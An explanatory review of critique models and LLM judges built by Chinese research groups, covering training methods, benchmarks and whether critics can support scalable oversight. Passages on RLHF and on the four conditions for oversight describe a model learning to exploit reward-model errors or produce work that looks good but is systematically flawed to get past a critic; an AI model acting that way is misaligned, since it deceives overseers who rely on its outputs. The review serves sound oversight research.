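# Critique models and LLM judges in Chinese academic research

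## What critiques and judges are for

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce new text. Its developers need to know how good its answers are. If a question has one short answer, a script can compare the output with an answer key, but someone has to read a translation, a long proof or a piece of software to judge it. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used other language models for this reading, a practice known as LLM-as-judge. Universities and public institutes in mainland China and Hong Kong have done a good deal of the open work on it, building models that judge, models that write criticism, and benchmarks (standard sets of test items) that measure how well such models perform.

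Critique models and LLM judges cost less than human judges, and they might also help people supervise systems whose work people cannot check alone. The second benefit is much harder to achieve and to demonstrate. This section examines how far the Chinese research serves that purpose and how far it mainly saves money.

### A critique and its verdict

Suppose a shop sells notebooks at 3 yuan each and takes 20% off the total for orders of ten or more. Asked the price of twelve notebooks, a model calculates that 12 × 3 = 36 and that 20% of 36 is 7.20, and answers 7.20 yuan.

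A useful critique of this answer might read: "The multiplication is right, but 7.20 yuan is the discount. The question asks for the price after the discount, so subtract 7.20 from 36 to get 28.80." A useless one might read: "The final answer is wrong. The solution should explain its steps more fully and check the calculation again."

A critique is a written assessment of a model's answer that points out faults and may suggest repairs. The verdict is the short result attached to it, such as "wrong", a score, or a preference between two answers. Both critiques of the notebook answer correctly judge it wrong, but only the first would help anyone fix the solution. A critique could even reach the correct verdict by claiming that 12 × 3 is 38. Researchers call such an invented fault a hallucination.

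A generative judge is a model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. A critique model, or critic, is a model trained to write critiques, usually so that someone or something can correct the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI study, separated the tasks by what goes in and what comes out:

| Task | Input | Output |
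|---|---|---|
| Answering | question | answer |
| Judging the answer | question, answer | whether the answer has flaws |
| Critique | question, answer | critique |
| Judging the critique | question, answer, critique | whether the critique is valid and helpful |
| Correction | question, answer, critique | new answer |

A reward model is a model whose scores steer the training of another model. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, a position paper led from Tsinghua University, write it as a function r(x, y), which gives a number for how well response y answers query x. Developers first fit r to pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. They then adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

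average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's outputs have drifted from those of the model at the start of this stage, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that drift. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The formula has no term for whether y is true, so training pushes the model towards whatever r scores highly, including any outputs that r scores highly by mistake. A generative reward model works the same way, except that it writes a critique before giving the score.

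### Cheap evaluation and scalable oversight

Human judgment is slow. Contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI took a median of around fifty minutes to write one critique, according to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). A strong commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can stand in for the contractor, but each call also costs money. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how automatic judges reduce the expense of human annotation, and how open models fine-tuned on critiques that GPT-4 wrote, such as Auto-J, reduce the expense of GPT-4. Developers also use judges' scores in training, by fine-tuning the model on the answers that a judge rates highly.

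For this purpose a judge is good if it agrees with the people it replaces, which assumes that those people judge well. Scalable oversight drops that assumption and looks for ways to let people, or weaker models they trust, supervise systems whose outputs they cannot reliably check alone. Huang and colleagues describe the aim as helping "relatively weak overseers" to supply reliable supervision, either by having powerful models produce the feedback themselves or by having strong critics assist human annotators. The first approach is hard to tell apart from cheap evaluation, since in both cases a model does the judging and a person may never look at the result. A person still decides in the second approach, but Huang and colleagues listed how a copilot model can help experts give reliable feedback on extremely challenging tasks as an unsolved problem.

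On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A day later the company withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports the withdrawal and adds that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts connected with his specialty. Seven seemed relevant to him, and just one came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

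About 42% of OpenAI's main results had a machine-checked proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A mathematician has to read the rest, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even when a machine has checked the code, a person has to confirm that it matches the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, did not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution.

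### Why a critique might help

Proposals for critique-based oversight rely on the idea that checking a solution can be easier than producing it, and that checking a specific complaint about a solution can be easier still. For example, finding a sign error somewhere in hundreds of manuscripts is tedious, but an expert may need only minutes to confirm it once someone has pointed to the line.

Saunders and colleagues tested critics on several artificial tasks, including a logic puzzle in which checking a critique is easier than solving the puzzle. The solver has to set nine variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, and there are 512 possible settings. A critique of a wrong setting names one clause that fails. In their example, the clause is "not g, or f, or a", in a setting where g is true and both f and a are false. A reader can confirm the fault by looking up those three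 values, without solving the puzzle or reading the other clauses. Saunders and colleagues compare this to complexity theory, which studies problems whose solutions are quick to verify but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find.

The argument has limits. Although one failed clause is enough to prove an answer wrong, the answer may still be wrong when a critic finds no fault. Many critiques are also harder to check than a failed clause, and a critique is of little use to a supervisor who cannot follow it. McAleese and colleagues warn that reviewers may struggle to validate a free-form critique that makes obscure claims. They also did not investigate complex bugs whose causes are spread across many lines of a program.

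A critique may leave out information the model has about an answer's flaws, even when the model is large. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could name the flaw. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew.

### Two studies from OpenAI

Later work on critics follows much of the pattern set by these two OpenAI papers. Saunders and colleagues used summaries that answer a question about a passage. They built their training data from more than 6,000 such questions and summaries, along with critiques written by paid annotators. In the main experiment, annotators had to list as many faults in a summary as they could, some working alone and others with eight critiques from the model. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from people who had deliberately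 planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

Annotators found about 50% more faults when they were shown the model's critiques. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries with this help and 54% without it. Planted flaws tested whether people shown eight critiques would simply accept bad ones. Annotators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without (each figure has an error of about 5 points), while the share of critiques that the flaw's author considered valid was almost the same, at 71% with help and 73% without. The gain therefore looks real, but it is less clear that it came from the model having better insight than people, because people still wrote more helpful critiques than the model did. Annotators were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. The paper describes the effect as getting annotators to be more careful, and a careful annotator with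 enough time could have checked these summaries unaided.

McAleese and colleagues moved to computer code, where the reviewers were less clearly able to do the job. They trained a critic from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, mostly on data from a procedure they called tampering. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractor also tried to insert bugs that an existing critic would miss at least once in three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and a reward model was trained to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to score well with that reward model.

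Contractors who did not know who or what had written each critique preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The model also caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors were experienced and of the kind OpenAI employed in production, though the paper does not claim that they were the best reviewers who could be hired.

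The price was false alarms. Critics that caught more bugs also invented more, and the authors built a search procedure to control the trade. It generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised

so that a larger λ gave a more thorough critique with more spurious complaints in it. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and hallucinated less, mostly because contractors deleted some of the critic's comments. The teams still made more false claims than contractors working without help.

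A further test went beyond code and applied the critic to ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". People then re-examined the answers where it reported a problem, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without any critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage somewhat, because the 24% appears to cover only answers the critic had flagged. Still, it suggests that people had been missing faults they could recognise once they saw them.

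### Four conditions for oversight

A critic can score well on a benchmark and still be of no use to a supervisor who lacks the expertise to judge the work. The standard used here has four conditions, drawn from the stated aim of oversight in this literature and from the weaknesses the papers acknowledge in their own tests.

A critique is needed only when neither the critic nor the supervisor has a ground truth to consult, meaning an answer key or program test. Experimenters may keep a hidden key to measure the result, as both OpenAI teams did with planted faults. McAleese and colleagues say they want a method for long, open-ended tasks without a ground-truth reward, but critics trained without the tampered code did much worse, so known bugs were very important to their training.

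The supervisor must also be weaker than the model it supervises. In ordinary distillation, where one model trains on another's outputs, the teacher is usually the stronger model. Huang and colleagues point out that the situation they worry about is the reverse. A study in which GPT-4 corrects a much smaller model therefore has little bearing on how to supervise GPT-4's successors.

The third condition is that the final human judgment improves. McAleese and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which tries to improve a person's assessment of the model's answer, from self-correction, which tries to improve the answer itself. An experiment on oversight therefore has to compare people's judgments with and without the critic, because a higher score for the revised answer is evidence of self-correction.

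Finally, a critic may be accurate on answers not written to fool it but fail when a model is trained against it and rewarded for answers that get past it. Saunders and colleagues describe how a model might learn to produce work that looks good but is systematically flawed. They did not know whether their encouraging results would hold if both the answering model and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

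Neither OpenAI study meets all four conditions. Their main strength is that both measured human judgment directly. Both nearly meet the condition that the supervisor be weak, and the code study comes closer because its contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge the code required. Neither study trained an answering model against its critic. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal test would compare models trained with and without critique-assisted labels, but that it was too expensive.

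### The Chinese research groups

Chinese academic work here means research with at least one author at a university or public research institute in mainland China or Hong Kong. Many of these papers also have company co-authors, but research by companies alone counts only where a firm has put the methods to use. The main groups at Tsinghua University are Minlie Huang's CoAI group and Jie Tang's Knowledge Engineering Group, which wrote the superalignment paper with a colleague at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. The Beijing Institute of Technology and Shanghai AI Laboratory collaborate on benchmarks, including CriticEval. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built Auto-J, and a team with members at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has experimented with recursive critique, in which people or models criticise critiques. The Chinese University of Hong Kong,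 Shenzhen, is the other main centre, mostly for work on training critics.

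## How open judge models are trained

An open judge model is one that anyone can download and run. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning an open chat model, which means training it further on examples of the new task. Each example contains a question, one or two answers, and the judgment that the model should learn to write. Good written judgments are scarce, unlike questions and answers, so most Chinese teams have trained their judges on judgments written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. In 2023 the stronger model was usually GPT-4 or its predecessor GPT-3.5, which ran the early versions of ChatGPT.

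### Building Auto-J

A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several partners built Auto-J, a judge with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) first sorted the requests people send to chatbots into 58 scenarios, such as writing an email or solving a mathematics problem. They then wrote 332 criteria by hand. For a request to plan an event, the criteria include whether the steps are realistic, whether the plan covers everything essential and whether the layout helps.

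The answers came from seven public data sets, in which each question has two model-written answers and a human label marking the better one or a tie. GPT-4 was given the scenario's criteria and compared the two answers. The team discarded every judgment whose verdict contradicted the human label and stopped at 100 usable judgments per scenario, which left 3,436. This filter checked only the verdict, so judgments that picked the right answer for false reasons could remain in the training data.

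Auto-J also had to critique single answers. When GPT-4 had the criteria for this task, it followed them so closely that it missed points they did not cover. The team therefore asked GPT-4 for two critiques of each of 960 answers, one with the criteria and one without, and used a third call to merge them and add a rating. The human labels compare pairs of answers, so the team could not use them to check these critiques.

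In early trials, Auto-J was given the criteria along with the answer, and it often just paraphrased them. The team left the criteria out of the final training input, so the model had to learn them from the judgments it was trained to imitate. To counter position bias, the tendency of a judge to favour whichever answer is in a particular position, the team included every pair twice in training, the second time with the answers swapped and the judgment rewritten to match.

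### How well Auto-J judged

The main test had 1,392 pairs with human labels. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and its verdict counted as agreement only if it matched the human label both times. Agreement was 54.8% for Auto-J, 61.9% for GPT-4 and 42.7% for ChatGPT.

Those figures are better than they look, because the chance level is low. A judge that guessed at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would have to pick the right label twice, which it would do about 11% of the time. A judge that always answered "tie" would score 27%, because 373 of the labels are ties. The chat model from which the team trained Auto-J scored 29.0%, only slightly more.

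Auto-J seems to have beaten ChatGPT mainly because it was less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the answers were swapped, ChatGPT kept the same verdict on 62.5% of pairs and Auto-J on 83.4%. Dividing each model's agreement rate by its consistency rate gives its agreement with people on the pairs where it kept its verdict, which was about 68% for ChatGPT and 66% for Auto-J. This comparison is rough, because the pairs on which ChatGPT was consistent were probably the easier ones.

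To evaluate the written critiques, the team had GPT-4 and four graduate students judge which of two models had better criticised each of 232 answers. GPT-4 preferred Auto-J's critique to its own in 54.3% of cases and its own in 44.8%. The students preferred Auto-J's in 46.1% and GPT-4's in 36.2%, and called the rest ties. That is about 107 wins to 84, a gap that two equally good critics would produce by chance about one time in ten. Against the chat model it was built on, Auto-J won 84.5% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged but only 49.1% when the students did. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favoured Auto-J's tidy structure, while people paid more attention to the content.

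One of the showcase examples supports that suspicion. A user asks how to grill salmon, and the answer says to cook it skin-side down for five to seven minutes, until it flakes easily with a fork, then for another three to four minutes. Auto-J's critique lists missing cooking times as a fault, then quotes those times in the next sentence. It also faults the answer for giving no detailed way to tell when the fish is done, and recommends citing credible sources. The critique is long and well organised, but it lists faults that the answer does not have.

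A version of Auto-J trained to output only its verdict, without a critique, agreed with people 55.0% of the time, practically the same as the full model. The critiques may still be useful to readers, but they did not noticeably improve the verdicts in this test.

### What other teams changed

*PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) came before Auto-J and had a narrower purpose. A team from Peking University, Westlake University and Microsoft Research Asia built it to find the best training settings for small chat models, which means comparing the outputs of many slightly different versions. To create the training data, they had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of answers and write a verdict, a brief reason and its own reference answer. They had no human labels for this data, so they showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the verdict changed. About 300,000 examples remained,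 including any in which GPT-3.5 made the same mistake both times.

Human experts compared answers from five chat models trained with settings that PandaLM picked against answers from the same models trained with standard settings. On average, the experts preferred the models with PandaLM's settings on 79.8 of 170 questions and the standard ones on 25.2.

JudgeLM gives a score to each of two answers instead of only naming a winner. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4 as the source of both JudgeLM's training labels and its test labels. A high score on this test therefore means that JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4, which is useful to know if the aim is to replace GPT-4 cheaply.

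CritiqueLLM, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, tackled a different weakness. Judges that copy GPT-4's direct output tend to write generic critiques, above all when they have no good answer for comparison. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIQUELLM*, therefore built their data in stages:

1. GPT-4 answered each question, and people checked its answers and corrected them where necessary.
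2. With the corrected answer as a reference, GPT-4 scored and criticised the answers of ten models.
3. One prompt turned the critiques of two separate answers into a comparison. Another removed any mention of the reference but kept the points that it had brought to light.
4. The team applied these two prompts in both possible orders and kept a comparison only if both routes named the same winner. This removed 7.7% of the comparisons.

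The student thus learned to write critiques without a reference by imitating ones that GPT-4 had written with a reference. It has 6 billion parameters and trained on about 36,000 examples. On pairs from a Chinese benchmark called AlignBench, again without references, it agreed with human labels 58.8% of the time, compared with 70.3% for GPT-4. Removing the explanations from the training data lowered the student's agreement to 51.6%, so explanations mattered more here than they had for Auto-J. The two results are hard to reconcile, but the models and data differ so much that each could be right for its own case.

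Ke and colleagues also report that when CritiqueLLM ranked eight chat models by their average score without using reference answers, its correlation with human scores was 0.954, where 1 is perfect. For individual answers, the correlation was 0.366. Errors on single answers cancel out over hundreds of questions, so a judge can rank models soundly while often misjudging individual answers. Accuracy on individual answers is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular proof or piece of code.

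*CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, pooled data from earlier projects, including 287,000 items from PandaLM, 100,000 from JudgeLM and 380,000 from UltraFeedback, a collection of GPT-4's feedback that a Tsinghua team had used to train its own critique model, UltraCM. The labels used to train the first judges were out of date by 2024, so a newer open model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the older items again. The final mix had about 900,000 entries, of which three-fifths were preference data without critiques, one-fifth were critiques and one-fifth were ordinary chat training data.

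Raising the share of bare preferences in the training data from 66% to 83% lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score on the laboratory's own benchmark, which requires judgments in several formats, from 0.697 to 0.438. Its score on RewardBench, a common test of about 3,000 pairs, rose slightly, so a team that looked only at RewardBench would have picked the 83% model, which could no longer write a proper judgment.

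*Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from Tianjin University, had models write a separate set of criteria for each question. The team argued that criteria for a broad category such as "writing" or "planning" never fit every case. Two models then judged each answer, and the team dropped any answer on which their scores differed. Users can give Praetor new criteria at the time of judging, which Auto-J does not support. Training with shared criteria instead of individual ones lowered agreement by 2.3 points, averaged over six tests. Leaving out the copies of each pair with the answers swapped, a method Auto-J had used two years earlier, lowered it by 5.0 points.

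### What students learn from their teachers

A judge that copies a stronger model may also copy its mistakes. Leng and colleagues concede that Praetor's data may carry biases from the models that generated it, and that they have no good way to find these biases because they do not know which ones to look for.

The more serious problem may be that student judges learn so little of their teacher's ability. Huang, Qu and colleagues, from Harbin Institute of Technology, Baidu and the Beijing Institute of Technology, ran several judges on each other's tests and then on misleading pairs, in which the wrong answer reads better than the right one, for example because it is longer or more fluent. Across four sets of these pairs, Auto-J chose the right answer between 21% and 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. JudgeLM and PandaLM did about as badly, while GPT-4 scored between 64%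 and 77%. The students had learned to favor polished writing far more strongly than GPT-4 does.

Huang, Qu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier fitted to one kind of data. As evidence, they trained a small model that can only output a label. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for JudgeLM itself, but it scored only 31.7% on Auto-J's test, compared with 53.6% for Auto-J in the same study. Their conclusion therefore fits JudgeLM better than Auto-J.

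They also asked Auto-J to judge answers only on factual accuracy, and then ran it again with its usual prompt. The scores were nearly the same (58.3% and 59.6% on question answering), which suggests that the instruction had no effect. This fits both the diagnosis and Auto-J's design, since Auto-J had learned its criteria during training and a sentence in the prompt could not replace them.

CritiqueLLM's mistakes can be compared directly with those of its teacher, GPT-4. ChatGPT revised its answers after reading critiques from each model, and GPT-4 scored the revised answers out of ten against references. In logical reasoning, the average score fell from 5.32 to 4.46 with GPT-4's critiques and to 5.14 with CritiqueLLM's. In mathematics, GPT-4's critiques raised the score slightly, while CritiqueLLM's lowered it from 6.16 to 6.00. CritiqueLLM therefore shared its teacher's weakness in logic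 and also had a weakness in mathematics. Ke and colleagues examined the failures by hand and found critiques that misdescribed the reasoning in the answers.

Such judges may still save money. Huang, Qu and colleagues used the small judge's verdict when it assigned that verdict a high probability, and sent the remaining cases to GPT-4. They report matching GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost.

### Whether a student can exceed its teacher

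Auto-J was trained only on GPT-4 verdicts that matched human labels, and it ended seven points behind GPT-4. In principle, this filter could produce a student that agrees with people more often than its teacher does. If GPT-4 agrees with people on 62% of pairs and the team discards the other 38%, every remaining verdict matches the human one, and a student that learned the pattern perfectly would surpass GPT-4. But the discarded pairs are probably the difficult ones, so the training data lacks examples of how to handle the cases GPT-4 gets wrong.

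Auto-J may write better critiques than GPT-4, which generated its training critiques. If so, a simple explanation is that each training critique took three calls to GPT-4, while the GPT-4 critiques it was compared with took one. Auto-J could therefore have learned from better critiques than GPT-4 writes in a single call.

The claim that PandaLM surpassed its teacher, GPT-3.5, is weaker. In tests by Huang, Qu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 69.0% on PandaLM's own test set, compared with 64.4% for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 scored higher on the test sets of three other judges. Wang and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter version also surpasses GPT-4, again on PandaLM's own test set.

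A newer and better-documented attempt, *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team working entirely at Amazon Web Services in the United States, though its model is built on Alibaba's open Qwen3. Several strong models judged a pair of answers separately and then discussed their disagreements, and a final judge settled the matter if they could not agree. In one example, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take four hours, and both answers say sixteen hours. One panel member prefers the clearer answer, another calls them equally good, and the third points out that shirts dry side by side, so both are wrong. A simple vote would also have produced a tie, but one of the two votes for a tie would have been based on bad arithmetic.

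The team started with 20,000 labelled pairs and kept the discussions in which the panel's verdict matched the human one, about 8,500 in all. They trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write out the whole discussion by itself, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. Although both stages used human labels, the model scored slightly lower than the panel on RewardBench (91.3% against 94.5%). It has about a twentieth of the panel's combined parameters.

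CompassJudger-1, by Cao and colleagues, is the best counterexample, because it slightly outperformed one of its teachers on some tests. Its versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 84.2% and 85.4% on RewardBench, while the larger model that had relabelled their data scored 83.2%. On English questions where ordinary users had voted, the 32-billion version scored 61.4% and the relabelling model 61.5%. On Chinese ones, the 32-billion version led by about two points. Both versions had also learned from large amounts of preference data from other sources.

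Voting needs no human labels, so it would be more valuable for oversight if it worked. If three judges were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 78% of the time. But models trained on similar text often make the same errors, and voting cannot remove those. Qian and colleagues trained the same student model on different kinds of data and compared the results before any reinforcement learning. The student scored 88.1% on RewardBench when trained on a single model's reasoning, 88.5% with the majority vote of several models, and 89.5% with full discussions. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, the scores were 77.6%, 78.6% and 83.8%. Discussion clearly beat voting on RM-Bench, but the team had again used human labels to choose which discussions to keep.

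*MultiCritique*, a related method for training critique models, also draws on several models and filters their output. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) reports better results than with earlier critique data sets, and a further gain from reinforcement learning. These results are evidence for using several teacher models, but they do not show that the trained model outperformed its teachers.

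Human labels are the most reliable part of these methods, but they exist only where people can already judge the answers. Three trained annotators labelled 2,500 pairs for PandaLM's test set, and the team removed those on which the annotators strongly disagreed, leaving about 1,000. Wang and colleagues explain that the removed pairs required extra knowledge or information that was hard to obtain. The test set therefore leaves out the hard cases, where a human supervisor would most want help.

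### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Leng and colleagues reran the older judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They again counted a verdict only if it was right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Auto-J scored 36.1%, PandaLM 14.7% and CritiqueLLM 13.6%. The 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger-1 reached 49.2% and Praetor 49.1%, level with GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, at 48.6%. On Auto-J's own English test, scores rose much less, from 54.6% for Auto-J to 55.9% for Praetor. Perhaps people's preferences on everyday requests vary too much for any judge to match them much more often.

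The most recent comparison is by Qian and colleagues, who measured accuracy on three benchmarks where guessing would give about 50%:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgePanel | 14 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (general model) | 70 | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| Skywork-Critic | 70 | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Think-J | 32 | 63.7 | 90.5 | 79.8 |
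| CompassJudger-2 | 7 | 63.4 | 89.2 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 27 | 56.5 | 79.2 | 69.2 |

JudgePanel's lead deserves some caution because the Amazon team tested its own model against competitors. More surprisingly, on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-70B (second row) beat every specialised judge in the table except JudgePanel, although it is a general reasoning model with no special training as a judge. On RewardBench, most of the specialised judges scored within a point of it. For difficult questions, the ability to work out the answer seems to matter at least as much as training on other models' judgments.

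## Scoring a critique by its verdict or by the correction it produces

RewardBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench record which of two answers a judge preferred, not the reasons it gave. A critic needs a different test because its reader wants to know what is wrong with an answer. Free text is hard to mark automatically, so researchers have looked for proxies that a script can check, such as the critique's verdict or the corrected answer that a model writes after its critique.

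### CriticBench

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, tested 17 models on up to three tasks. A model first answered a question itself (generation), then judged whether another model's answer to it was right (critique), and finally rewrote that answer using its own critique (correction). The questions came from 15 existing data sets in five domains: mathematics, common sense, programming, symbolic reasoning (such as working out dates) and what the paper calls algorithmic tasks (such as counting the objects in a list). Eight models supplied the 3,825 answers to be judged.

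Three benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 have been called CriticBench. Here the name means the Tsinghua benchmark. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google Research and the University of California San Diego, used the name for a set of about 3,000 answers, and CriticEval was also called CriticBench for a time.

Lin and colleagues labeled each answer by using a script to compare it with an answer key and GPT-4 to check it, and people settled any disagreement. In one question, one machine makes a yo-yo every six minutes and another makes one every nine, and the task is to find how long they take to make ten in total. The correct option is C, 36 minutes. A model calculated 120 minutes but still chose C. The script marked this answer correct, but GPT-4 and the human reviewer marked it wrong.

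The critique score is an F1 score, which combines two rates:

precision = wrong answers flagged ÷ all answers flagged

recall = wrong answers flagged ÷ all wrong answers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a critic reads 100 solutions, of which 52 are wrong. It flags 40 as wrong and is right about 30 of them. Its precision is 75% (30/40), its recall is about 58% (30/52), and its F1 is about 65%.

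In CriticBench, 51.6% of the answers are wrong, so a critic that judged each answer by coin toss would get an F1 of 50.80, which is the paper's baseline. A critic that marked every answer as wrong would get a higher F1 of 68.1, with a precision of 51.6% and a recall of 100%.

With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.19, Auto-J 65.29 and GPT-3.5 60.17. Lin and colleagues take Auto-J's lead over GPT-3.5 as proof that training on critiques works. They may be right, but GPT-4 was the only model in these runs to beat the 68.1 that a model would get by flagging every answer as wrong. Below 68.1, a model may score higher because it judges answers more accurately or only because it flags more of them. The share of answers flagged also varied with the prompt. Without worked examples, the chat model Vicuna-13B flagged 22% of the answers when asked only for a verdict and under 5% when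 also asked for an analysis.

Checking was not always easier than solving. GPT-4 solved 94.7% of the algorithmic tasks but had an F1 score of only 63.5 when judging other models' answers to them. GPT-3.5 solved 90.4% and had an F1 score of 46.2, compared with 40.5 for a coin toss. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but gaps this wide suggest that a plausible wrong answer can mislead a model that would have solved the problem on its own.

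The models did even worse at correction, lowering accuracy from 48.37% for the original answers to an average of 45.57% across 15 models. GPT-4 raised accuracy to 69.83%, but it reached 76.15% when it answered the questions without seeing the original answers.

The problem was mostly with answers that were already right. In a further run, the models rewrote only the wrong answers, and average accuracy rose to 54.91%. If the models made the same corrections in both runs, those corrections raised accuracy by about 6.5 points, while changes to right answers lowered it by about 9.3.

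### Weaker models as judges of stronger ones

The abstract of CriticBench says that weaker models can judge a stronger model's answers better than the stronger model can, which seems to bear directly on oversight. The body of the paper makes a more cautious claim, that some weaker models "approach or even exceed" the stronger model's score on its own answers. Lin and colleagues read this as a sign that the weaker models might be better judges of those answers. Their example is UltraCM, the critic from Tsinghua, which came close to GPT-4's own level in judging GPT-4's answers.

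However, Luo and colleagues had already found that even the best models struggled with self-critique, so a weak model can outperform it and still be unreliable. Lin and colleagues also found that strong models were consistently better critics than weak ones, and that critique scores rose roughly in line with the ability to answer the questions. The best available judge of a strong model's work would therefore usually be another strong model. The result supports having a different model do the checking, but it offers little assurance that a weak supervisor can be trusted.

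In a related finding, every model gave the right verdict on many questions where it could neither answer the question nor correct the answer given. Luck would produce a good number of these cases, since a coin toss also gives the right verdict about half the time. The finding is therefore also weaker evidence than it looks for Lin and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the model has knowledge it does not express in its own answers.

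### Right verdicts with poor critiques

Luo and colleagues argued that comparing a verdict with the true label tests the critic's analysis implicitly, since the analysis led to the verdict. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, doubted this. The team came from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and Alibaba's Qwen team. They took 100 mathematics problems from CriticBench and had Qwen2.5-72B criticise a solution to each. Graduate students in science and engineering then read the critiques with the correct solutions beside them. These are the results, in percent of all critiques:

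| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3 | 14.6 | 69.9 |
| Poor critique | 26.0 | 4.1 | 30.1 |
| Total | 81.3 | 18.7 | 100 |

A critique with a correct verdict still counted as poor if it missed the real error in a wrong solution or claimed an error in a correct one. CriticBench's scoring would pass all such critiques.

Tang and colleagues write that about 30% of low-quality critiques passed as high quality, but their table implies about 86%. Poor critiques account for 30.1 points in the table, and 26.0 of those points are critiques that passed because their verdict was right. The 30% figure roughly matches the share of passing critiques that were poor, which is 26.0 of 81.3 points, or about 32%.

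The 32% is more useful than the 86%, which depends on an odd rule. The students rated a critique with a wrong verdict as poor only if its analysis contradicted that verdict. A critique therefore counted as good even if it invented an error in a correct solution and rejected the solution because of it. If every critique with a wrong verdict counted as poor, the share of poor critiques that passed would be 58%. The 32% would not change, though the sample is so small that the true share could be some ten points higher or lower.

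### Scoring the corrected answer

RealCritic's alternative is to have the critic correct the solution and then check the new answer against the key. Tang and colleagues define performance as

average over questions x of I(y_correction), where (y_critic, y_correction) come from the critic, given x, s and the instructions

Here s is the solution under review, and I equals 1 if the corrected answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the share of questions whose corrected answer is right. The critic is prompted to go through the solution step by step, stop at the first error, keep everything before it and rewrite the rest.

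The benchmark has 2,093 questions from eight data sets, five of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions, mainly in science. It tests critique in three modes. In self-critique, the model reviews its own solution. In cross-critique, it reviews another model's solution. About half of these solutions are correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. In iterative critique, the model sees its earlier attempts and reconsiders them over several rounds.

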